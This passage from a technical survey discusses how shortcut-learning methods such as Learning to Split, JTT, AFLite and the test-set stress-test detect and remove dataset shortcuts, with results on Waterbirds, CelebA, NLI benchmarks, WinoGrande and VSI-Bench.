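They compared this with earlier methods, both with and without shortcut annotations in the validation data. When annotations were available, researchers used them to choose settings. The table gives worst-group accuracies, some taken from earlier papers.

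| Method | Waterbirds, annotated | Waterbirds, not annotated | CelebA, annotated | CelebA, not annotated | MNLI, annotated | MNLI, not annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 41.1% | 67.9% | 60.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% | 70.2% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 78.7% | 64.5% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% | 72.6% | 64.4% |
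| Group DRO, predicted shortcut | 88.2% | – | 88.9% | – | 77.7% | – |
| Group DRO, Learning to Split | – | 86.1% | – | 83.3% | – | 72.1% |

Without annotations, Just Train Twice (JTT) loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, and ends up slightly worse than ERM on both. Its advantage over ERM on these datasets therefore depended on someone knowing the shortcut and annotating it.

The row "predicted shortcut" is a baseline that Bao and Barzilay say others had overlooked. If the validation data have annotations, a classifier can learn from them to predict the shortcut in the training data, and group DRO can form its groups from the predictions. The classifier was right 94.8% of the time about the background in Waterbirds, 97.7% about gender in CelebA and 99.9% about negation words in MNLI. Using the annotations this way beat the best earlier method by 4.8 points on average, and on CelebA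 and MNLI it matched group DRO with true training annotations.

The baseline used 1,199 annotated examples on Waterbirds, 19,867 on CelebA and 82,462 on MNLI. But JTT needed only 119 annotated images on Waterbirds, so it may still be a reasonable choice for someone who can annotate a hundred images but not a thousand.

Learning to Split beat the best alternative that uses no annotations by 23.4 points on average. Most of that lead comes from CelebA, where it was 42 points, compared with 7 on MNLI. Learning to Split also lowers average accuracy, which on CelebA was 87.2%, compared with 95.8% for ERM. XRM, which also uses no group labels, later did better on CelebA.

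Another way to choose settings is to reuse the reference classifier. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) groups the validation data by true label $y$ and by the label $b$ that a biased classifier predicts, then averages the accuracy of the new model $f$ over the groups. With $K$ classes:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,b} \mathrm{Acc}\big(f;\, S_{y,b}\big)$$

Here $S_{y,b}$ is the set of validation examples with label $y$ and prediction $b$. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds that the biased classifier misclassifies as landbirds form one of four groups, so they count for a quarter of the score, however few they are. The score is useful only to the extent that the biased classifier's predictions follow the shortcut.

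Newer papers still treat the dependence on annotations as a problem. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, object that existing methods often need either group labels or an extensive search over settings. They propose a method that avoids both by using the whole training history of a helper model. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids the annotations that early stopping usually requires.

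Kumar's method blurs each training image after the classifier has finished training and records whether the prediction changes. The idea is that blurring easily changes a network's predictions on exceptions it has memorised. On Waterbirds, the blur changed about 70% of the predictions in each shortcut-conflicting group, but only 7.3% for landbirds on land and 3.5% for waterbirds on water. Using these changes to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were used. These results come from a single run on one dataset. Of the 462 images picked out, 293 were not shortcut-conflicting, so a model that used only the background would classify 63% of them correctly. The set is therefore a poor test of a target model, like JTT's, although it is useful for retraining.

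### Mislabelled examples

Bao and Barzilay name two situations where their algorithm fails. The first is label noise, or wrong labels in the data. Because the Splitter has access to the labels, it can create a large gap by putting correctly labelled examples in the training part and mislabelled ones in the test part. Training a model to do well on both parts would then force it to memorise the wrong labels.

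When 10% or 20% of the labels on MNIST digits were randomly changed to wrong ones, Learning to Split put more than 99% of the mislabelled images in the test part. This may help with finding annotation errors, but it also means that a large generalisation gap is not in itself evidence of a shortcut.

A mistake set has the same weakness, and even a small amount of label noise can leave most of it mislabelled. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, including 240 shortcut-conflicting ones. Suppose 10% of all labels are flipped at random and a reference classifier uses only the background. Its mistakes are about 216 shortcut-conflicting images with correct labels and 456 ordinary images with wrong ones, so 68% of the mistake set is mislabelled. With 20% noise, the figure is 83%. A target model that recognised every bird would score only 32% on the mistake set with 10% noise and 17% on the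 one with 20%, and someone might wrongly conclude that it relies on the background.

Waterbirds has some wrong labels even without added noise. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and pictures whose background already contained another bird. They corrected the labels and removed those pictures. ERM then had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, which they compare with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Part of the difference may come from the training set-up, since ERM reaches 72.6% on the uncorrected data in other papers. Still, some of the errors that researchers attribute to the background probably come from wrong labels or extra birds in the pictures.

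### Separating label noise from shortcuts

The usual methods against shortcuts give hard examples more weight, whereas those against label noise give them less weight or remove them. A network has to memorise both kinds of hard example, as *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes, so Kumar's blur test would probably pick out mislabelled images too.

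Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, measured the damage by flipping labels at random. The first three rows of the table give their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. The other rows are from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, whose method is called POTER.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
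|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| kNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

At 20% noise, JTT's average accuracy was 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The extra weight on the error set probably made the wrong labels outweigh the right ones, so the model learned to predict the opposite class.

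Oh and colleagues propose selecting examples by the classifier's uncertainty instead of its mistakes. Their method, END, uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

The formula does not contain the example's label, so a wrong label cannot raise the score directly. In a simplified linear model, they prove that wrong labels are no more common among high-entropy examples than in the data as a whole, but are more common among high-loss examples. The prediction for a waterbird on land is uncertain because the bird and the background point to different labels. If someone labels a landbird on land "waterbird", the prediction stays confident because the bird and the background still point to the same label.

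This needs a different reference classifier from the ones that XRM and similar methods aim for. A classifier that used only the background would be equally confident about every bird on land, so its entropy could not distinguish the waterbirds from the landbirds there. The classifier must also respond to the core feature, but without memorising the wrong labels, so Oh and colleagues train it with a bounded loss, which limits the influence of any single example, and penalise overconfidence. Even so, with 30% noise, at most 30% of the selected images were shortcut-conflicting. That is well above their 5% share of the data, but most of the images in a test set built from this selection would still not conflict with the shortcut.

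Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, examined which of the two remedies should come first. Running noise-removal methods first removed nearly all the mislabelled examples but also many shortcut-conflicting ones. Giving the shortcut-conflicting examples 50 times the weight beforehand protected them. Their method, DENEB, therefore uses entropy to sample shortcut-conflicting examples more often, then trains with a method that resists label noise. On a ten-class Colored MNIST with 1% shortcut-conflicting images and 10% noise, DENEB reached 91.8% accuracy on unbiased test data, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training and 63.2% for JTT. On photographs where the shortcut was an added corruption such as blur, the gain was negligible at the same rates (26.1% against 25.4%).

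Making the reference classifier resistant to noise does not solve the problem. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, explain that such a classifier predicts the true label of a mislabelled example, which disagrees with the recorded one, so the example still counts as a mistake. They instead correct the labels before collecting a biased classifier's mistakes. Each example takes the majority label of its nearest neighbours in a trained network's feature space, where images of the same class lie close together. The table lists this method as kNN-RAD.

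Neighbours help only if most of them have the right label. When noise affected only the two shortcut-conflicting groups of Waterbirds, raising its rate from 10% to 60% lowered kNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird", so the recorded labels support the shortcut. POTER still reached 78.3%, but it had validation images with correct labels and group annotations. It gives more weight to training images whose features more closely match those of validation images with the same label from the shortcut-conflicting groups. A landbird on land labelled "waterbird" looks unlike the real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight.

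*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a carefully annotated set, and its method gives almost all mislabelled examples from the small groups a weight close to zero. The most reliable way to separate noise from shortcuts therefore requires the annotations that Learning to Split was meant to avoid.

### A shortcut without exceptions

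The second failure Bao and Barzilay name occurs when every samoyed in the data is on grass and every polar bear is in snow. However the Splitter divides these images, the background predicts the label perfectly in both parts, so a Predictor that uses only the background scores 100% on the test part. The search may still find a hard split based on something else, such as wrong labels, but it cannot reveal the background shortcut. A mistake set cannot reveal it either, because a reference classifier that uses only the background makes no mistakes. To reveal it, someone has to add an image from outside the dataset, such as a polar bear on grass.

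Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest that a model should at least decline to answer in such cases. If cows appear only on grass, the data can't settle whether "cow" refers to the animal or the grass. Their method, MaskTune, trains a classifier, hides the regions of each image that most influenced its prediction, and trains the classifier for one more epoch on the masked images. If the first version relied on grass, the second has to use the animal. MaskTune then multiplies the probabilities that the two versions give to a label, and answers only if the product exceeds a threshold.

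For linear models, let $s$ be the hidden feature and $z$ the remaining ones. When there are more features than examples, $s$ can be written as $\beta^\top z$ on the training data. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues prove that the models trained with and without $s$ agree on a new input exactly when this relation holds there too. A cow on a beach breaks it, so the models disagree and the system can abstain, even though the training data contained no such cow. The disagreement does not show which feature is the shortcut. The experiments on abstaining used ordinary photographs and house numbers with no planted shortcut, so they do not test this case directly.

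## Removing what simple classifiers get right: AFLite and WinoGrande

Adversarial filtering removes or replaces the items that are easy for a chosen model, whereas Learning to Split keeps every item and looks for a hard way to divide the dataset. The idea is that many items are easy only because of a shortcut, so a model should need the core features to do well on what remains. Researchers have mostly applied adversarial filtering to language benchmarks, where the shortcuts are often patterns in how people or programs wrote the items.

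### Replacing easy wrong answers: SWAG and HellaSwag

The first version of the method kept the questions and replaced their wrong answers. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built 113,000 multiple-choice questions from video captions. Each question gives the start of a scene, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and four possible continuations. The right answer is usually the real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier might therefore find the right answer just by recognising human writing.

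To prevent this, Zellers and colleagues used the language model to generate 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and a filter to select nine. In each round, the algorithm trained a group of classifiers on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones, then ran them on the other 20%. If the classifiers easily rejected a wrong ending, the algorithm replaced it with one they were more likely to mistake for a real one. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. The researchers gave these classifiers only features of style, such as sentence length and common words, which should not determine what happens next in a video.

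People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, and the best model 59.2%. The language model BERT soon reached 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) then found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still scored 74.8% when it received the four endings without the start of the scene, compared with 25% for guessing. The endings still contained clues that the 2018 filter had been too weak to detect.

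Even with BERT as the filter, replacing endings works only if the generator can write wrong answers that lack the clue. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% with endings from the old language model, however many the algorithm swapped, but it fell below 30% with endings from a newer model, GPT. HellaSwag uses GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them, and adds questions from how-to articles. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on it, while people scored 95.6%.

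### How AFLite works

AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering") removes whole items, so it needs no generator and can run on an existing dataset. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced it to filter a set of about 53,000 questions with two possible answers each. With their settings, it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model, here RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions and discard those. Use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding.
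2. Draw 64 random training parts of 10,000 questions. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings in each part, and let it predict the answers to all the questions outside that part.
3. Give each question a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided that they score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining questions until fewer than 500 reach the threshold.

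The embeddings stay fixed throughout, so each round requires only 64 small linear classifiers. If $E(i)$ is the collection of predictions for item $i$ from classifiers that did not train on it, and $y_i$ is its label, the score is

$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{|\{\hat y \in E(i) : \hat y = y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}$$

A question's score can change as other questions are removed, as an example with invented counts shows. In the first round, each classifier trains on 10,000 of 47,000 questions, so a given question is outside the training part about 50 times out of 64. Suppose 45 of those 50 predictions are right. The question's score is 0.90, above the threshold, but it stays for now because 500 others score higher. Many rounds later, 20,000 questions remain, and the question is outside the training part about 32 times. Most questions with the same pattern are gone, so the classifiers no longer learn it, and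 only 20 of the 32 predictions are right. The score is now 0.63, and the question stays in the dataset if its score does not rise again.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe AFLite as an approximate solution to an optimisation problem. The aim is to find, among all subsets $S$ of the data $D$ with at least $n$ items, the one on which the simple classifiers do worst on items outside their training parts:

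$$\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| \geq n} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \tilde p_S(i)$$

The subscript shows that the scores depend on which items remain. Checking every subset would take too long, so AFLite repeatedly removes the items that contribute most to the sum.

Removing items gradually also avoids reversing the shortcut. Removing everything that a shortcut-only classifier gets right would leave only its mistake set, and a new model could score 100% on that set by learning the opposite rule. Suppose a shortcut matches the label in 900 of 1,000 items. AFLite would ideally stop when about 100 matching and 100 conflicting items remain, because the shortcut then no longer predicts the label. A target model that relies on the shortcut scores about 50% on this filtered set and 0% on the mistake set, so the filtered set shows reliance on the shortcut less clearly but is safer for training.

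Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a single round of filtering by one model on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same task as MNLI. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the subset left by the single round and 62.6% on an AFLite subset of the same size. Reversed shortcuts may partly explain the gap, though Le Bras and colleagues did not test this.

### Building WinoGrande

WinoGrande is a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written questions about pronouns. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer. By 2019, language models were scoring about 90% on a variant of the challenge, and Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that shortcuts partly explained the scores.

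Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs of this kind. Three other workers checked whether each question had a clear answer that the words next to the pronoun did not give away, and about 53,000 questions passed. AFLite then reduced the set to 12,282 questions.

One pair that AFLite removed is about a monkey that loved to play with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting (or dull). A classifier can get the answer by matching the positive word with the thing he loved and the negative word with the thing he ignored. This pattern is hard to find by counting words because no single word reveals the answer.

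Sakaguchi and colleagues compared AFLite with random removal and with a filter based on how strongly individual words predict the answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the embeddings were for questions with different correct options. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random removal, 2.42 after the word-based filter and 0.12 after AFLite. This confirms that AFLite works as intended, but it is not independent evidence about shortcuts, because AFLite used the same embeddings.

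On the filtered test questions, people scored 94.0%, RoBERTa 79.1% and BERT 64.9%. Both models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, when given only the text around the pronoun. These scores, like those on HellaSwag, date from 2019. The language models of 2026 are far stronger than BERT and RoBERTa, so these gaps between model and human accuracy are not evidence that either benchmark is still hard.

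### Accuracy before and after filtering

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to four existing datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, QNLI (where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question), and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The filter used embeddings from RoBERTa for the language datasets and from EfficientNet-B7, an image network, for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Model | Full data | Random subset | Filtered data |
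|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| SNLI | BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 90.3% | – | 66.2% |
| QNLI | RoBERTa | 93.7% | – | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |

AFLite cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, and a model trained on less data usually does worse. To control for this, Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on 92,000 pairs chosen at random. It lost only 4.3 points, compared with 30.0 after filtering, so most of the drop comes from which pairs AFLite removed.

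The control does not separate the effect of filtering the training data from that of filtering the test data, because AFLite had filtered both in the last column. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained 18 language models on full training sets and filtered only the evaluation data. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the ordinary MultiNLI questions. With the strongest filter, none scored above 45% on the questions that remained, where guessing would give about 33%. So the remaining questions are hard even for models trained on unfiltered data.

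A weaker filter produces an easier dataset. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on SNLI when the filter used older word embeddings, and 71.4% when it used BERT's.

### Training on filtered data

If AFLite removes shortcuts, a model trained on the filtered data should do better on tests from other sources. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all of SNLI, on a filtered subset of 182,000 pairs, and on a random subset of the same size. One of the outside tests was HANS, in which the second sentence of each pair reuses words from the first. They used only the pairs in which the first sentence does not entail the second, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment gets them wrong.

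| Outside test | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, unbroken part of the first sentence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, grammatical unit of the first sentence | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests, reasoning | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests, spelling errors | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

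Filtering helped most on HANS, which targets a known shortcut, although the 38.5% result varied widely between runs. On the seven parts of the other two collections, including four that the table leaves out, training on the filtered subset and training on full SNLI gave results less than three points apart. For world knowledge, training on the random subset worked better than either.

The image results are weaker. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs difficult for image classifiers, EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% after training on the filtered images, compared with 8.5% after training on a random subset and 20.6% after training on all the images.

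Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, found that filtering can also do worse than random removal. They trained a network on filtered handwritten digits and tested it on three other collections of digits. Its average accuracy was 33.7%, versus 46.0% after training on all 10,000 images. Random subsets also gave better results than filtered subsets of the same size. For question answering, they adapted the method to remove questions that a model could answer from the passage alone. Average accuracy on six outside datasets fell from 32.9% to 21.4%. That experiment had no random control, so some of the loss may come from having 90% less training data. Their results for sentence pairs are so nearly identical to those of Le Bras and colleagues that they do not count as a replication.

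In WinoGrande, a model's accuracy depends heavily on how many training questions AFLite removes. RoBERTa reached 79.1% accuracy after training on about 41,000 questions, including those that AFLite had removed. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on only the 9,248 training questions that remained after filtering, it did no better than guessing. Training it on 10,234 randomly chosen questions gave 74.7%, so the small size of the filtered set was not the problem.

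Less drastic filtering gave the opposite result. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) used AFLite to select a third of the WinoGrande training questions, roughly 13,500. RoBERTa scored 76.8% on the validation questions when trained on this third, and 73.3% when trained on a random third. On the original Winograd questions, the scores were 86.6% and 85.6%.

Another experiment by Swayamdipta and colleagues suggests why the smaller set failed. They ranked the training questions by how much RoBERTa's confidence in the right answer fluctuated during training, and trained a new model on the 17% with the largest fluctuations. It did no better than guessing, but it learned the task when they replaced a tenth of these questions with easy ones. AFLite's final training set probably also had too few easy questions for RoBERTa to start learning from.

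### Easy for a good reason

An item may be easy because a model has learned the skill the item tests. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that adversarial filtering can remove whole skills from a benchmark if the filtering model already has them. A new model that lacked one of these skills would not score lower for it. They also expect filtering to make datasets less diverse.

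Le Bras and colleagues argue instead that filtering leaves more diverse examples. The butterfly and bird photographs that AFLite kept in ImageNet were less alike than those it removed, and included a cocoon and birds in unusual poses. But a benchmark of such images barely tests whether a classifier recognises an ordinary butterfly. Their SNLI examples raise the same concern. One removed pair is an easy but fair test of entailment, in which a sentence about a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand entails that a man smiles.

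AFLite can also unbalance the labels because, unlike Learning to Split, it has no penalty to keep label proportions steady. The filtered SNLI data contain many more neutral pairs than contradictions.

Human accuracy gives some idea of how much of the difficulty is legitimate. On SNLI, it fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering, a third of RoBERTa's drop. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may have removed some genuinely easy items. However, they calculated human accuracy from five annotators' labels for each pair, so the drop also means that the annotators disagreed more often about the remaining pairs.

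Phang and colleagues found the same pattern on SNLI and MultiNLI. The stronger the filtering model, the less the annotators agreed about the remaining pairs, whereas they agreed strongly about the pairs removed in the first round. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In one SNLI pair that AFLite kept, the first sentence describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the second describes a man giving a speech. The pair is labelled "neutral", but many readers would choose "entailment". Filtering also tended to hurt performance more for models built on the same pre-trained network as the filter than for others.

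Swayamdipta and colleagues estimated how common wrong labels are among hard items. They trained a simple detector on deliberately mislabelled examples, using RoBERTa's average confidence in the recorded label. It flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 training pairs. Two of them relabelled a sample and judged 76% of its flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. At that rate, about 11,400 of the flagged pairs are doubtful, or 2% of the data. If AFLite kept all of them, they would make up 12% of the 92,000 pairs left after filtering.

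AFLite usually keeps mislabeled items in natural data, because a wrong label tends to contradict the item's features and so gives it a low predictability score. Le Bras and colleagues found the opposite in an artificial dataset of two-dimensional points, where AFLite removed most of the points whose labels they had flipped. But those points also carried the artificial shortcut, which may still have predicted the flipped labels.

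WinoGrande has less of this problem because workers checked its questions before AFLite ran. The same detector flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 training questions, and people still answered 94.0% of the filtered test questions correctly. Low accuracy on WinoGrande is therefore better evidence that a model lacks an ability than low accuracy on filtered SNLI, where labels are more often in doubt.

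## Testing a benchmark with part of the input: hypothesis-only classifiers and the test-set stress-test

Most of the reference classifiers so far could have learned some of the core feature, and when they did, their mistakes pointed to the wrong feature. Withholding part of the input rules this out. If a task is meant to require a photograph but the classifier receives only the question, it cannot use anything in the photograph. Apart from lucky guesses, the questions it gets right can be answered without the photograph, either from shortcuts in the text or from general knowledge. Researchers call such a classifier a partial-input baseline. It doesn't need early stopping or a carefully chosen size.

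### Easy and hard parts of a test set

Each example in SNLI and MultiNLI is a premise followed by a hypothesis, with a label for the relation between them. The label should therefore be impossible to predict from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on only the hypotheses. They used fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

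Crowd workers left other clues in the hypotheses besides the negation words in contradictions. For each premise, a worker had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Replacing "dog" with "animal" is a quick way to write a true sentence, and adding a purpose gives one that might be true. The example in SNLI's instructions used the words "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and a purpose clause for the neutral sentence, which may have encouraged these habits.

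Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test sets by fastText's success. The easy part contains the pairs it classified correctly, and the hard part is its mistake set. They trained three leading models of the time on both sentences and tested them on each part:

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
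| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

A model that used only the clues fastText had found would score close to 0% on the hard part, so all three models must have used the premise to some extent. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models nevertheless rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The gap between the two parts may overstate this reliance, because mislabelled and ambiguous pairs also tend to end up in the hard part. The easy part, in turn, includes some pairs that fastText labelled correctly by chance. If clues gave fastText the correct label for some SNLI hypotheses and it guessed the rest at random, the clues would cover about half of the hypotheses, and lucky guesses would make up about a quarter of the easy part.

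Training only on the hard pairs could teach a model the reverse of these shortcuts, as training on any mistake set can. It would also leave out easy pairs that teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the clues across the labels rather than trying to eliminate them.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested ten datasets of sentence pairs and found that a hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a model that used both sentences (80.6%). They point out that such a classifier may be using knowledge of the world, which is more defensible than relying on statistical quirks of the dataset. The problem remains when language models write the hypotheses.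 *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on such data, and classifiers trained on one language model's sentences worked better on sentences from another model than on SNLI.

### Shortcuts that need both sentences

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot find a shortcut that depends on both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. When the premise contained A, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. When the premise contained C, the same three words stood for different labels. Neither code word reveals the label on its own, so they don't help a classifier that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can score 100%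 without understanding either.

They found a milder version in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. The gain equals 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the noun is "camera". Given the noun, the classifier correctly answered "contradiction", presumably because people in SNLI's captions usually smile at cameras. A person would not accept "camera" as enough evidence, so part of the hard set is still solvable by a shortcut, and high accuracy on it does not prove that a model understands both sentences.

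### The test-set stress-test

For models that process images or video, the usual partial-input check is a blind test, in which the model answers the questions without the images or video. This measures only what the model can already answer blind. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes also measuring what it could learn to answer blind. The advice in the title is for people about to release a benchmark, not for people training models to score well on one.

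Their main example is VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. *Thinking in Space* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, lists the templates that generated most of the questions, including one for counting the objects of some category in a room and one for estimating an object's longest dimension in centimetres. Questions made this way share regularities that a model can learn. For example, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, a benchmark of questions about photographs, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them, while a bookcase was closer in none of the 42 that mentioned one.

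The test-set stress-test (TsT) looks for such regularities by cross-validation:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Train a language model on the text and correct answers of four folds, without images or video. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B.
3. Score the model on the remaining fold.
4. Repeat until every fold has been the one held out.

Each question $x$ then has a bias score $s(x)$ from a model that never trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, $s(x)$ is the model's probability for the correct option. For a numerical question, it is partial credit, which *ReTAC* (2026) describes as the share of ten error limits, from 5% to 50%, that the estimate meets. Suppose a bed is 200 cm long and the model answers 216 cm, about the average for beds in VSI-Bench. The error is 8%, which meets nine of the ten limits, so $s(x) = 0.9$.

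A high $s(x)$ could come from knowledge that the model already had. Brown and colleagues therefore also compute its zero-shot score $s_{\text{ZS}}(x)$, the score of the same model before it trains on any of the questions, and subtract it:

$$\Delta s(x) = s(x) - s_{\text{ZS}}(x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{TsT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta s(x_i)$$

If the model scores 0.7 on a question about a refrigerator before training and 0.8 afterwards, most of the 0.8 comes from prior knowledge. If its score on a counting question rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the model has probably learned from the other folds that "2" is a common answer.

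The subtraction does not separate the two sources perfectly, because training also teaches the model the answer format. On CV-Bench, many zero-shot answers began with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave these answers credit for a random guess and found a gain from training of 13.1 points. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points.

### Five benchmarks compared

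VideoMME contains questions about many kinds of videos, and MMMU contains college-level questions with images such as diagrams. MMStar is a control because its creators chose its questions to require the image. The table shows Qwen2-7B's blind scores.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| – multiple-choice questions | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
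| – numerical questions | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

Before training, Qwen2-7B scores about 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so an ordinary blind test would not distinguish the two. In the stress-test, its score rises by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

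MMMU shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, yet Qwen2-7B gained nothing from training on the other folds. Brown and colleagues infer that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from pre-training knowledge. As further support, they report that in a family of models with language components of three sizes, larger models had higher blind scores on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench.

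The MMMU result depends on the scoring method. The gain was −0.7 points when Brown and colleagues averaged probabilities, but 5.4 points when they counted correct answers. The model also had only about 680 MMMU questions to learn from in each round, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench, so the amount of training data may explain some of the difference between the benchmarks. Brown and colleagues treat a small gain only as a lower bound on what a stronger model could learn.

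They also built a faster version of the test that trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on hand-written features of each question and shows which features are predictive. For questions about object size, nearly all the predictive power came from the average size of the object's category in the other folds. The forest scored 61.4% on these questions, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that relies on common answers. The average works well for dishwashers because their sizes barely vary (mean 90 cm, standard deviation 3 cm), but poorly for ceiling lights, whose sizes vary widely (mean 72 cm, standard deviation 56 cm).

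Random folds can exaggerate such results, because questions about the same room may fall into different folds. When Brown and colleagues kept each scene's questions in the same fold, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so it did not come mainly from recognising scenes.

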